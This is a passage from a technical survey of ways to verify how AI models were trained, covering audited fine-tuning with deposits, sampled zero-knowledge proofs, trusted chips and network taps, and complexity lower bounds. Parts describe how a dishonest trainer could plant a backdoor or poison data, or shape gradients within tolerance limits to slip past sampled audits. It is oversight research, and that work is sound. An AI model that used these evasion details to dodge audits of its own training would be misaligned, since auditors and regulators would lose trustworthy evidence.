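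This is still far less than most cryptographic proofs require. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program it covers. FlashProve has since reduced that to about 72 times for a forward pass, so the best proofs of running a model no longer take thousands of times as much computation as a second run.

### Random audits with deposits

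A full second run is unnecessary if the trainer has enough to lose from being caught. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to companies that clients hire to fine-tune a model. The company puts down a deposit, trains the model and commits to its checkpoints. A committee then repeats the training for a randomly selected share φ of the intervals between checkpoints. If a majority of the committee finds a false interval, the company loses its fee and some or all of its deposit.

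OVIG tolerates rounding differences and measures them in a new way, by comparing gradients. After repeating an interval, each committee member computes the gradient at its own final weights and at the weights the company claimed, using the same batch of data, and compares the two gradients number by number. Su and colleagues derive the limits on these differences from honest runs on ten types of chip, then triple them for safety. They compare the whole distribution of differences because a single overall distance can hide a large change in a few places.

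The tests covered two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. OVIG caught every interval in which the company had dropped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, computed in lower precision or altered the data. Su and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the limits and changed the gradients as much as those limits allowed, to alter particular answers. With intervals of 2,000 steps, this attack succeeded every time against a proof-of-learning distance check on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, but it never succeeded against OVIG. When Su and colleagues reused limits set on a different dataset, honest intervals failed the test at most 1.1% of the time.

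These detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee re-runs. In another experiment, manipulating 100 of 10,000 training steps changed a chosen answer but barely affected the model's benchmark scores. If those 100 steps were consecutive, they would fit into one or two intervals, and an audit of 5% of intervals would usually miss them.

Su and colleagues calculated costs for a fine-tuning run of a million steps that updates 25 million weights of Qwen3-4B, with a committee of five and intervals of 2,000 steps:

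| Share audited, φ | Intervals repeated, of 500 | Total compute relative to training alone | Committee's cost | Required deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1.031 | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | 25 | 1.143 | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | 50 | 1.284 | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | 75 | 1.424 | $18.60 | $181 |

OVIG recommends auditing 5% or 10% of the run. The extra computation in the table is about 0.3% plus 2.8 times the audited fraction φ, so at a fixed φ it stays the same percentage of training however long the run is. This may be an underestimate. Five committee members each repeating 5% of the run would be expected to add 25%, so OVIG's figure of 14.3% implies that a repeated step takes little more than half as long as the original. Checking 5% takes much more computation when the intervals are short. With intervals of one step, the total is over 16 times the computation used for training, mostly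 because the committee has to load and authenticate so many checkpoints.

The deposit has to make cheating a bad bet. Let p be the chance that the audit catches a false run, η the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest one, R the company's fee, and L the amount it loses from its deposit after a rejection. Honest work pays better if

    (p − η)·(R + L) > (money saved by cheating) + (1 − p)·(other gains from cheating)

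The left side is the extra expected loss from being caught, and the right side is what the company gains. The deposits in the table are almost exactly $24.34/φ plus the committee's cost, and $24 is roughly the price of the whole training run. The deposits therefore protect against a company that saves the full price of training but has only a probability φ of being caught, as it would if a single interval were false.

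A deposit large enough to deter cheating to save money may be too small to deter a cheat with another motive. If a backdoor were worth $1 million to the company, p were 5% and η were 0.5%, the deposit would have to be about $21 million for a job that costs $24. A fine is even less likely to deter a state hiding military capabilities. Su and colleagues assume, among other things, that participants are rational and that most of the committee is honest. The committee must also be able to see the data.

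Lowering φ as runs grow would make the audit sublinear but would require a larger deposit. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the example run at the EU threshold costs about $11 million. By the same rule, its deposit would be $220 million for a 5% audit and $1.1 billion for a 1% audit. An honest developer with a 0.5% risk of a false rejection would expect to lose $1.1 million and $5.5 million, respectively. If p falls to 0.5% or less, the left side of the inequality is zero or negative, so no deposit is large enough. With that error rate, only an audit that repeats more than 0.5% of the run can deter a developer who falsifies a single interval, and that is again a fixed share of C.

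## Design studies for very large training runs

Nobody has built a system that certifies the training of a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but researchers have published designs with cost estimates and measurements of a few components. These designs add equipment that monitors the chips, and they check only a sample of the run to keep the work manageable.

### Starting from the chips

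To catch training runs that a developer never declares, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that firmware on every specialized AI chip occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. An inspector could later retrieve these copies, and the developer would have to show which training run produced each one. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Consumer devices would be exempt.

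The developer would still need a way to prove a run's history. Shavit left this as an open problem that called for a new variant of proof-of-learning. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed their tests for training data later that year. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote Shavit's judgment that cryptographic proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights.

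*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification of an agreement between states into four parts. The verifier must confirm that training runs took place as declared, that they complied with the rules, that known data centers did no other large-scale AI work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A proof of training mainly helps with the first.

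According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimate that proving training in zero knowledge has an overhead factor of about 500,000. At that rate, proving the 14-day run at the EU threshold would occupy the same cluster for about 19,500 years. This estimate now looks high compared with results from newer provers. VeriLoRA's developers report a factor of about 1,000 for fine-tuning, and FlashProve's factor is about 72 for a forward pass, although both prove whole-number versions of the computation.

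### Freezing the record before choosing the sample

The most detailed design for a large run is the one Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published in June 2026. It covers the training of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes the hash that fixes the architecture, dataset and initial weights. The auditor commits to a secret random number, the audit seed.
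2. At every step, the developer's chips compute Merkle roots for six arrays in each layer: its input, its output and four arrays from the attention calculation. The developer publishes these roots in a chain, where each entry includes a hash of the one before.
3. Devices on the network cables separately record hashes of the traffic between machines.
4. When training ends, the auditor signs the last entry in the chain, which freezes the record, and then reveals the audit seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and array entries the auditor will check.
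5. The developer reloads the weights for each chosen step, reruns it, and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen entries are correct and match the published roots.

A developer who learned the seed earlier could cheat only in places the auditor would not check.

Waiting until the end of training creates a storage problem, because the cost estimate covers storing only the last 100 sets of weights. If the run takes 100,000 steps on 16,384 H100 chips at half their peak speed, those sets cover about the last 80 minutes of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest dividing the run into windows, each with its own audit seed, and finishing the proofs for each window before deleting its weights. They note that their security theorem for a single frozen record does not automatically apply to this version.

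### A record the developer doesn't write

All the Merkle roots come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. The network devices provide independent evidence by copying the weights, activations and gradients that machines in a training cluster constantly exchange, and hashing this traffic into a Merkle tree. For a sampled value that traveled between machines, the developer must open both its own tree and the network device's tree and show that they contain the same number.

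The auditor could own the tap, or the developer could use a programmable network card that signs its own records. The card is easier to install but protects less well against someone who can tamper with its firmware or supply chain. The security analysis assumes that whoever controls the tap does not collude with the developer.

Neither device monitors traffic between chips inside the same machine. Baker and colleagues explain that extending taps to individual chips would be hard because those links carry terabytes per second and manufacturers use proprietary designs or package the chips together with their memory. Even between machines, a tap might handle 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it has to hash or sample the data instead of storing everything.

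Matching the traffic to the computation is also unsolved. Nvidia's communication library splits up and combines numbers before sending them, in a format that depends on its settings and has no stable public specification. The auditor therefore needs an agreed map from bytes on the cable to entries in the developer's arrays. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a modified library, an extra software layer that puts the data into a standard form, or a documented mode supplied by Nvidia.

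### Proving what the chip computed

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point operations that the chips performed, rather than a whole-number version of the computation. Their prover is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a public checking program and proves that the program ran correctly. They would add special circuits for floating-point arithmetic.

A decimal example with three significant digits shows how such a circuit could work. The product of 1.23 and 45.6 is 56.088, which a chip would round to 56.1. The prover treats the digits as whole numbers:

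    123 · 456 = 56,088 = 100·561 − 12

It shows that the remainder, −12, lies between −50 and 50, and checks the position of the decimal point separately. Activation functions are simpler because the 16-bit format used in training has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list the exact output for every input.

Matrix products take up over 99% of the proof. Each multiply-and-add step needs about 90 constraints, the simple equations that a proof system checks. Because the chip rounds as it adds, the proof must follow every addition in the original order. An entry that sums 16,384 products therefore takes about 1.5 million constraints. Proving every entry would be far too slow, so the auditor samples 4,605 entries from each matrix product, or 500 for attention outputs, which take more work to check.

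### The estimated cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for a training run with a budget of $100 million:

| Component | Cost | Share of training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible computation | $1.6–8.2 million | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight chips |
| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software |
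| Proof of a first training step | About $1,000 | Under 0.01% | Estimate |
| Proofs of sampled computations | About $326,000 | 0.33% | Estimate |
| Storage of recent weights | About $50,000 a year | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Total | $2–10 million | About 2–10% | |

The only measured overhead comes from a model with less than 2% as many weights, and it rises with text length, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. Large runs often split individual matrix products across chips, which the test did not do. Existing methods for making the communication for such splits reproducible reduce its bandwidth by 64–89%. This could add 6–10% to each step, though less if the chips keep computing while data moves. Hashing with the current software adds 1.6–3.3%, about twice the figure in the table.

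The $326,000 would pay for 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass, 100 checks of six consecutive layers, and ten checks of a complete step. Checking a complete step takes about seven hours on 1,024 chips and costs $14,000. But the estimate for a "step" covers only 2,048 tokens. A batch of 16 million tokens contains about 8,000 pieces of that length, and each entry in the weight gradient sums contributions from all of them. An auditor would have to sample among the pieces too, or the proofs would need to cover much longer sums.

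Some of this added work grows more slowly than training compute, C. If the number of checks stays the same, the work of a complete check grows roughly as width times depth, or C^(1/3) under the scaling assumptions used earlier for matrix products. But the slowdown from reproducible computation adds work in proportion to C, so the developer's total overhead also grows in proportion to C.

### Five orders of magnitude

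Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude below the prevailing estimate, but the two figures cover different amounts of work. The earlier factor is for proving every operation, whereas the new percentage, even with the proofs included, is for checking only a tiny sample.

The total proving time stays low because the auditor requests only ten sampled checks. The design assumes that one chip will prove about a million constraints per second, or about 11,000 multiplications with their additions. In training, an H100 at half its peak speed performs about 250 trillion of these multiplications and additions per second. Proving every operation this way would therefore take about 2 × 10^10 times as long as training, over 40,000 times worse than the estimate the design is meant to improve on. Even a sampled check of a complete step takes about 2.6 million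 times as much chip time as training on the same 2,048 tokens.

By sampling 4,605 entries, the auditor has one chance in 10^20 of missing a deviation that affects at least 1% of a matrix. But in one of the estimate's matrices, which has 33.6 million entries, a developer could change about 5,000 and escape detection half the time, or change a single entry and almost always escape. Detecting changes to 0.1% of entries with the same confidence takes ten times as many samples.

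The audit also fails if the auditor checks none of the false steps. In their security analysis, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that 1% of steps are false and that the auditor checks 1,000 steps, so the chance of missing every false step is about 4 in 100,000. At $14,000 each, 1,000 complete checks would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. The ten complete checks in the cost table would miss every false step 90% of the time. The 10,000 cheaper checks help if a false step contains many false operations, but a step has at least 2,646 matrix products (three for each of the seven weight matrices in each of 126 layers). If every false step had just one false product, the cheaper checks would have less than a 4% chance of testing any of them.

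Verifying a limit on training compute is much easier. A model wider than declared would have weight matrices of the wrong shape, which one opening would reveal. Extra layers would break the link between the last declared layer and the loss. Extra training steps would appear in the network record. If the developer trained on twice the declared data, seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of finding an undeclared record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Each step's proof could also update a running total of operations and fail if the total exceeded the declared limit.

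This makes checking compute limits the most convincing use for the design. Claims that particular data was left out are far harder to check. In Anthropic's poisoning experiment, malicious documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. A 99% chance of detecting undeclared data at that rate would require about 2.9 million input checks, or 29 for every step of a 100,000-step run. Proving each check takes little compute, but the developer would need the weights from nearly every step to answer them all.

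### Thirty-six months

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. Their estimate depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems, three of which they consider critical: reproducible attention with little slowdown, a reliable map from network traffic to arrays, and a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the chips' own number format.

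They call the last of these the riskiest, because failure would require a new protocol. Nobody has done it for a full language model. The first target is a transformer with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than the model in the cost estimate. An approximate version of sum-check might reduce the main proving work by a factor of 10 to 100, if researchers can make it distinguish rounding errors from fraud.

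Hardware faults could also make honest developers fail the audit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting a fault, during a run of ten million chip-hours. When the developer reruns an affected step, the chips will probably give the correct result, which won't match the published roots. If each error falls in a different step of a 100,000-step run, an auditor making 1,000 complete checks would encounter between one and ten. The auditor would need a way to excuse these failures without excusing deliberate changes.

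The design also does not yet cover several common kinds of training: reinforcement learning, runs spread across multiple data centers, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. For reinforcement learning, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks that a program can score automatically.

### What a trusted chip attests

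Another option is for the chip to certify the computation. Baker and colleagues describe a design in which each chip holds a private key that its owner can't read, and a feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to run. After training, the chip signs a certificate that records, in effect, that code with hash A ran on data with hash B and produced weights with hash C. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the developer's commitments. This could take far less computation than a cryptographic proof, because nobody has to prove that the arithmetic was done correctly.

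The auditor still needs to know what the code does because, as Baker and colleagues point out, "training" code could ignore the training procedure and copy in finished weights hidden in the data. A developer could also withhold certificates for some runs. To guard against this, the chips could keep a protected count of the certificates they issue, or the auditor could compare the computing time recorded on the certificates with the total available. In a large cluster, the chips must also check each other, because one modified chip could pass unrecorded data to the rest.

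The same approach could certify a single property of training. In differentially private training, the developer limits how much each record can influence the gradient and then adds random noise. Xia and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs that show, step by step, that the developer did both. A trusted chip could instead run an approved program that applies the limit and adds the noise, and then sign the result. The auditor would then rely on the chip's security for the privacy claim.

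That security depends on the chip's designer, manufacturer and firmware writers, and on preventing the owner from tampering with the chip. Baker and colleagues cite a report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing trust in hardware. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Developers and governments can already use the technology where the stakes are lower. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the organization OpenMined have piloted it for confidential safety tests.

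### Trust, secrecy and access

A third approach is to repeat sampled computations in a place that both sides control. Baker and colleagues call their version a trusted cluster. The auditor supplies and protects the chips, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively prefers such isolated checking, with network taps to collect evidence, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also combines simple monitoring devices in data centers with a jointly verified data center for private computation.

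| Design | What the auditor must trust | What the developer reveals | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every operation | Cryptography and the proof software | Usually the architecture | None to the data center |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Cryptography, the proof software and the network devices | Number of layers and approximate size | Network cables throughout the run |
| Trusted cluster | Its own chips and the evidence collected from the run | Weights, data and code, inside a guarded building | A shared site, and usually network taps |
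| Signed certificates from chips | Chip designer, manufacturer and firmware | Hashes and signed results | Inspections for tampering |
| Shavit | Chip firmware and the tracking of chips | Records that explain saved weights | Chips and their supply chain |

Zero-knowledge proofs are expensive compared with repeating the computation. In the 405-billion-weight example, the ten complete checks cost about $140,000 and together cover 20,480 tokens. The run costs about $1,000 per step, so the same money would pay for repeating about 140 steps, each with millions of tokens. The price of repeating steps excludes building and guarding the trusted cluster, which the auditor could use for many runs.

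Repeating steps therefore looks like the better choice for a domestic regulator. The European Commission can already demand a model's weights and source code, so a developer gains less from using a proof to keep them secret. The Commission would still need the training data and a trustworthy record of the run. Rival states have a stronger reason to accept the overhead of zero knowledge, because neither may be willing to bring its most valuable models into a shared building. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design still requires each state to accept monitoring devices inside the other's data centers, or to trust network cards that the other side operates.

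## Lower bounds: which costs are unavoidable

Someone may find methods that need fewer resources than those described so far. A lower bound is a theorem that no method can need less than a certain amount. Two have already come up: the number of steps an auditor must repeat to catch a rare false step, and the number of records PAC verification needs. Others set minimums for how much the verifier reads and how much the two parties exchange, or restrict which assumptions a certificate can rest on. The prover's work is the largest burden in practice, but very little has been proved about how far it can be reduced.

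### The prover must read the data

Someone has to run the training with or without an audit, so the lower bounds here concern only the prover's extra work. Some of that work is unavoidable because the commitment has to fix every record. If the prover computed the commitment without reading one of the records, it would fit any version of that record, and the prover could choose a version later. Committing to D tokens therefore takes time at least proportional to D.

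The following application to training is an original calculation, not a published theorem. If data and weights grow in proportion, D grows as C^(1/2). With 20 tokens per weight, D is about 1.8·C^(1/2), or 5.8 trillion tokens in the earlier example. C^(1/2) eventually outgrows any fixed power of log C, so a prover who has to commit to a new dataset must do more than polylog(C) extra work.

| Extra work | Operations at C = 10^25 | Growth if C rises 1,000-fold |
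|---|---|---|
| (log C)^2 | 6,900 | 1.25 times |
| (log C)^7 | 2.7 × 10^13 | 2.2 times |
| One operation per token | 5.8 × 10^12 | 32 times |
| C^(5/6), the estimate for proving matrix products | 6.8 × 10^20 | 316 times |

The lower bound is about 120 million times smaller than the C^(5/6) estimate, and the ratio grows as C^(1/3). No known theorem rules out a proof that falls between them. The lower bound is also negligible compared with training, which takes 5.5 million chip-hours. At 17 bits per token, the dataset takes up about 12 terabytes, which one processor could hash in three and a half hours at an assumed gigabyte per second.

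The data floor disappears if somebody has already committed to the data, for instance when the developer trained an earlier model on them. It also disappears if a short program generates the data, as when a program plays games against itself, because a commitment to the program and its seed then fixes all the data. But the prover must also commit to the final weights, which are new in every run. The number of weights also grows as C^(1/2), so polylogarithmic extra work is possible only if hashing the weights counts as part of normal operations, as it might for a company that hashes every file it stores.

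Another assumption is that training does not produce a commitment to the data as a by-product. The final weights cannot serve as one, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

### A verifier without a commitment

A verifier who holds the Merkle root of the dataset needs only a few openings. If nobody has hashed the dataset, as with some public web archives, the verifier can look up any record but cannot read them all. A change to a single unread record could then make the developer's claim false.

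Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, studied what such a verifier can still achieve if the goal is relaxed. The verifier must accept when the claim is true of the data, and must reject with high probability when more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change to make the claim true.

Suppose a verifier wants to check that a file of n letters consists of two palindromes, one after the other. Working alone, the verifier doesn't know where the second palindrome begins and has to read about √n letters. If a prover says where it begins, the verifier can pick random letters and compare each with its mirror image. If at least 1% of the letters would have to change to make the file two palindromes, each comparison finds a mismatch with probability at least 2%, wherever the prover claims the second palindrome begins. About 230 comparisons therefore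 find a mismatch 99% of the time.

Rothblum and colleagues proved that every claim a very shallow circuit can check has an interactive proof of this kind with roughly √n queries and √n bits of communication. For 5.8 trillion tokens, √n is about 2.4 million. They also proved that, for some simple claims, the queries and communication in any protocol with a fixed number of rounds must together grow as a power of n. Goldreich (2026) gives a new explanation of these limits in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*.

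The limits are stricter when the prover sends only a single message. Gur and Rothblum found a natural problem with an almost exact trade-off, in which reading a tenth as much of the data requires a proof about ten times as long. For some other properties, even a proof as long as the data barely reduces how much of the data the verifier must read.

These theorems hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but they suit training poorly because the training circuit is so deep. The relaxed goal is also too weak for some audits. Anthropic's experiment used 250 poisoned documents among roughly 155 million. To detect a change that small, a verifier must read on the order of 1/ε documents, where ε is the fraction changed, or about 620,000 here, whatever help the prover gives. The practical solution is for one trusted party to hash the archive once and publish the root for every later verifier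 to use.

A verifier must also know which computation the proof is about. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum note that for an arbitrary circuit, learning this takes time proportional to the circuit's size, because changing one gate can change the result and a verifier that skipped that gate would not notice. A verifier can avoid this for training because training repeats the same step.

### How short a conversation can be

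Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, proved a limit on the number of bits that prover and verifier exchange. If c bits are enough to prove any true statement of some kind, a computer without a prover can decide whether such statements are true in time

    2^(O(c)) · poly(n)

where n is the length of the statement. The theorem assumes nothing about cryptography, but it covers only proofs that are sound against provers with unlimited power.

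To see why it holds, suppose the whole conversation is 20 bits long, so that only about a million conversations are possible. A computer can arrange them in a tree and work backwards from the ends. Where the prover moves, it takes the reply most likely to lead to acceptance, and where the verifier moves, it takes the average, estimated from a sample of the verifier's random choices. This gives an estimate of the highest chance of acceptance any prover could achieve. In the standard definition, that chance is at least 2/3 for a true statement and at most 1/3 for a false one, so the computer can tell whether the statement is true.

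The limit is weaker if only the prover's messages are short. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, even after relabelling the points. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. The prover answers with a single bit, yet in 1997 nobody knew a fast way to decide the question without a prover. When the verifier keeps its random choices secret, as it does here, Goldreich and Håstad's bound assumes that the computer deciding the claim without a prover also gets instant answers to hard search problems.

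For training on public data, the theorem imposes no useful limit. Anyone can determine whether the statement is true by rerunning the training, which takes time roughly proportional to the square of the dataset's size. The theorem's poly(n) factor already covers that time.

If the dataset is private, the statement to prove becomes "there is some dataset that this algorithm turns into these weights", and deciding whether it is true might require searching all possible datasets. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) gives evidence that for the hardest problems of this form, called NP-complete problems, a prover cannot send much less than the ordinary written proof, which here would be the 12-terabyte dataset. This evidence applies if the verifier wants one method that works for every algorithm, because some "training algorithms" could treat the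 dataset as a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem. It does not show that the problem is this hard for gradient descent on an ordinary network.

If the dataset is committed to with a Merkle root, demanding soundness against a developer with unlimited computing power is almost meaningless. There are about 2^(10^14) possible datasets of this size, but only about 2^(4.6 × 10^12) possible settings of 289 billion 16-bit weights, and the root adds just 256 bits. On average, an enormous number of datasets share each root and final model that training can produce, so such a developer could probably find a false dataset that fits both. A commitment that this developer could not open to two different datasets would have to be different for every dataset, and so about as long as the data.

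Kilian's protocol avoids the limit by assuming that provers cannot find two inputs with the same hash. Its communication is polylogarithmic, even for statements about private data. Goldreich and Håstad wrote their paper partly to show this difference between arguments like Kilian's and proofs, which must hold even against provers with unlimited computing power. Short certificates for private training therefore depend on limits to the prover's computing power.

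The size of the limit depends on how hard the underlying problems are, and estimates of their difficulty have changed. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables n. In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes time roughly exp(n/√(log n)), according to Aaronson (2026) in *Podcast about the Topic*. A conversation about 3SAT might therefore be shorter than n bits by a factor of √(log n), which is about seven for 10^14 variables. That changes little for an auditor, but it shows that such limits rest on conjectures.

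An earlier conjecture held that checking a proof that a formula has no solution can't be much faster than trying all 2^n possibilities, if the proof has a fixed number of rounds. Williams (2016) disproved this too, in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, with a proof that takes about 2^(n/2) time to check. The proof encodes the results of running one circuit on K inputs in a single polynomial, which the verifier checks at a random point.

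This method needs no cryptographic assumptions and appears to suit running one network on a batch of K records, but its proof length is proportional to the polynomial degree of the circuit. If every layer squared its inputs, the degree would double with each layer and reach about 2 × 10^34 after 114 layers.

### One message and no hash idealization

The other well-known limit concerns certificates that a prover publishes in a single message. Micali's certificates rely on the random-oracle idealization, and Gentry and Wichs asked in 2011 whether a more ordinary assumption could be enough. Lipmaa and Pavlyk, in *Gentry-Wichs Is Tight*, describe their theorem as a conflict between four properties:

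- The certificate is succinct.
- It is sound even if the prover chooses the false statement after seeing the public setup string, which is called adaptive soundness.
- It covers problems whose true and false statements are hard to tell apart.
- Its security rests on a falsifiable assumption, such as "factoring is hard", where a referee can efficiently check whether someone has broken it.

No scheme can have all four if its security proof is a black-box reduction, meaning a procedure that turns any successful cheat into an attack on the assumption without using details of how the cheat works. Gentry and Wichs imagine a cheat with unlimited computing power that produces short certificates for false statements. The reduction is efficient, so it cannot distinguish these from honest certificates for true statements and would work just as well with honest ones. Because honest certificates are easy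 to make, the reduction could then break the assumption without any cheat.

The argument fails for deterministic training on public data, because the reduction can detect the cheat by rerunning the training and checking the statement. Certificates for deterministic computation can therefore have all the other properties at once. Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* that researchers have built them for all such computations from standard assumptions, including learning with errors.

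The theorem can apply when the data is private, because the statement the verifier checks again refers to a dataset that somebody would have to find. If the developer commits to the data, the commitment's root fixes the dataset, so only one final model is correct, and a scheme for deterministic computation can make it infeasible to certify two different models for the same root. But this doesn't prove that the developer knows any dataset with that root, which is what the auditor wants to establish.

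Giving up one of the four properties is often acceptable. Lipmaa and Pavlyk give up adaptive soundness and construct a certificate for all NP statements (those with an efficiently checkable witness) from falsifiable assumptions, one of them new. For training, this means the developer must fix the claim before anyone generates the setup string. That is awkward for a developer who certifies a new model every few months, though an auditor could generate a fresh string each time.

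Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, found barriers to building SNARGs with setup strings shorter than the witness, even when adaptive soundness is not required. One barrier applies when a prover extends a proof of an NP statement step by step, as a developer would want to do to certify a long training run on private data. This result assumes that learning with errors is hard even for attackers with nearly exponential time, and it rules out only certain black-box reductions. The witness for a training run includes at least the 12-terabyte dataset, so a setup string as long as the witness would be seriously inconvenient.

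Two recent proposals rely on new mathematical conjectures instead. Hsieh and colleagues' certificates are secure if, among other assumptions, a weak system of mathematics cannot prove that certain logical formulas lack short proofs. *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) proposes another candidate. Its security follows from learning with errors and a conjecture about polynomials in many variables, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Computer Science/Discrete Mathematics Seminar I* (2026).

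This affects how confident an auditor can be in a certificate that somebody checks years later, but not how much work the prover does. An auditor who is present can avoid the problem by using Kilian's interactive protocol.

### Why nobody has a lower bound for the prover

No theorem shows that the prover's overhead factor must grow with the length of a general computation. For computations on bits, if a constant soundness error is acceptable and suitable hash functions exist, Ron-Zewi and Rothblum's linear-size prover shows that the factor need not grow. It is not known whether the factor can approach 1 or whether some computations always require extra work proportional to C.

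A lower bound showing that proofs must add substantial work for the prover would have to apply to a specific computation, because some computations can be proved with little extra work. For example, Thaler's protocol proves an n×n matrix product with O(n²) extra work. The bound would also have to limit the verifier's work, since a verifier who can repeat the whole computation needs no work from the prover. Finally, it would have to hold for every possible protocol, including ones not yet invented.

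The main difficulty in proving a lower bound is that the prover doesn't have to use the stated algorithm. If a shortcut produces the same final weights, the prover can take it and use the time saved to generate the proof. A lower bound must therefore rule out every such shortcut, which researchers have found very difficult for any computation. Until November 2026, nobody had proved that any comparably simple problem needs more than a linear number of gates in a general Boolean circuit.

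An OpenAI model then proved such a bound in a paper on a different subject. The bound is for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives it as n·(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. OpenAI had not announced this part of the result. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, who work outside the company, noticed it in the paper.

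This removes one obstacle, but a bound on solving a problem is not a bound on proving the answer. Take the list 7, 3, 9. A prover can supply the sorted list 3, 7, 9, and the verifier checks that each number is larger than the one before. To confirm that the two lists contain the same numbers, the verifier picks a random z and checks that

    (z − 7)(z − 3)(z − 9) = (z − 3)(z − 7)(z − 9)

In a large finite field, two different collections of numbers almost never pass the check, which takes a number of field operations proportional to the length of the list. The new theorem still applies to a circuit that receives only the original list, and the prover has to sort it. A lower bound on overhead would require showing that producing the proof takes substantially more work than finding the answer.

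The main result of the same OpenAI paper makes proofs look better. It shows that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent for multiplying square matrices. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the lower bound covers exact arithmetic circuits over every field, and that algorithms OpenAI published in October come arbitrarily close to it. Infobae gives the minimum as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions.

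The theorem rules out an O(n²) multiplication algorithm, which would have cancelled the advantage of Thaler's protocol. With any multiplication algorithm, the overhead must shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/4). This is slow, since n^(1/4) is only about 11 for n = 14,550, the width of the network in the earlier example. If chips ever used the fastest possible algorithm, counting matrix entries as before would give C^(20/21) instead of C^(5/6). Current chips use methods much closer to the schoolbook one, so C^(5/6) remains the relevant estimate.

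Another OpenAI result from November concerns the Fourier transform, which many provers use to encode their data. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports a new algorithm that takes about n·√(log n) steps instead of n·log n, with a matching lower bound for linear circuits. If the bound carries over to the finite fields that provers use, any encoding based on this transform will have an overhead per number that grows with n, though only as √(log n), which is about 5.5 for a billion numbers. Provers can avoid this overhead by using error-correcting codes that can be encoded in linear time.

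VP ≠ VNP, the most famous of the November theorems, shows that some polynomials need more than polynomially many arithmetic operations. It doesn't help here because training takes polynomial time, and the open question about proofs of training concerns a constant factor.

### Can a digest replace the training history?

Proofs of training concern what an auditor can check, but researchers who study how a model works may also want to calculate things about it. Some of those calculations could be much easier with the training data than with the weights alone. A Merkle root doesn't help with them, because it commits to the data without making anything about the data easier to compute.

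Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks' behavior, asked whether a more useful summary always exists. In Aaronson's abstract version of the question, x is the training data and random choices, a string of n² bits, and f(x) is the trained model, a string of n bits. The question concerns properties that depend only on f(x) but are easy to compute only for someone who has x. Is there always a digest g(x) of about n bits that is easy to compute from x and makes all of them easy to compute?

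Aaronson offers a possible counterexample based on factoring. Let N be the product of two large secret primes p and q, and let the "model" be

    f(x) = b^x mod N

for a fixed number b. The properties are the values c^x mod N for other numbers c that are powers of b. Each of them depends only on the model, because b^x determines c^x. Someone who has x can compute any of them quickly by repeated squaring, but there is no known fast way to do it from b^x alone.

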